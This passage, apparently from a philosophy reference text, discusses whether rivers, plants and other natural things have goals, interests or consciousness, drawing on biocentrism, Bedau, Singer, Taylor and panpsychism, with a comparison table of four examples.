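Biocentrists can avoid the result because they appeal to a thing's directedness towards its *own good*, not just towards some end. Even if water has the goal of reaching lower ground, it is no better off when it gets there. But this reply fails if a thing's good consists in reaching its goals, because a dammed river would then be worse off. The apparent circle between goals and goods therefore matters in ethics. Someone who explains goods in terms of goals needs a definition of goals that excludes water, while someone who explains goals in terms of goods, as Bedau does, has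 to show that water has no good.

Mossio and Bich allow that some ecosystems might have closure, so a river together with its fish, insects and wooded banks might have a goal even if the water alone does not. The law can protect a river without settling these questions. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river, and companies have long been legal persons too.

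Having a goal, having interests and being conscious are three different things. The table gives a plausible view of four examples, although philosophers dispute several of the entries.

| Example | Does it have a goal? | Does it have interests of its own? | Is it conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub vortex | Probably not | No | No |
| Steam engine with a governor | Perhaps a steady speed | No, but its users do | No |
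| Sunflower | Yes, such as staying alive | Yes, if interests do not require feelings | Presumably not |
| Rat looking for food | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that only something that can suffer or enjoy itself has interests. On his view, the sunflower has none, and whether waterfalls have goals makes no difference to how we should treat them. His disagreement with Bedau about interests is partly verbal, since both could agree that water keeps a plant healthy. His more important disagreement is with Paul Taylor, over whether a plant's health matters morally for its own sake when the plant feels nothing.

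Consciousness might also occur without goals. Kodaj distinguishes the view that plants and foetuses have plans from panpsychism, the view that all physical objects have experiences. A panpsychist could think that falling water has a faint experience without having a goal. If that experience could be painful, the pain would be bad for the water whether or not it had a goal.
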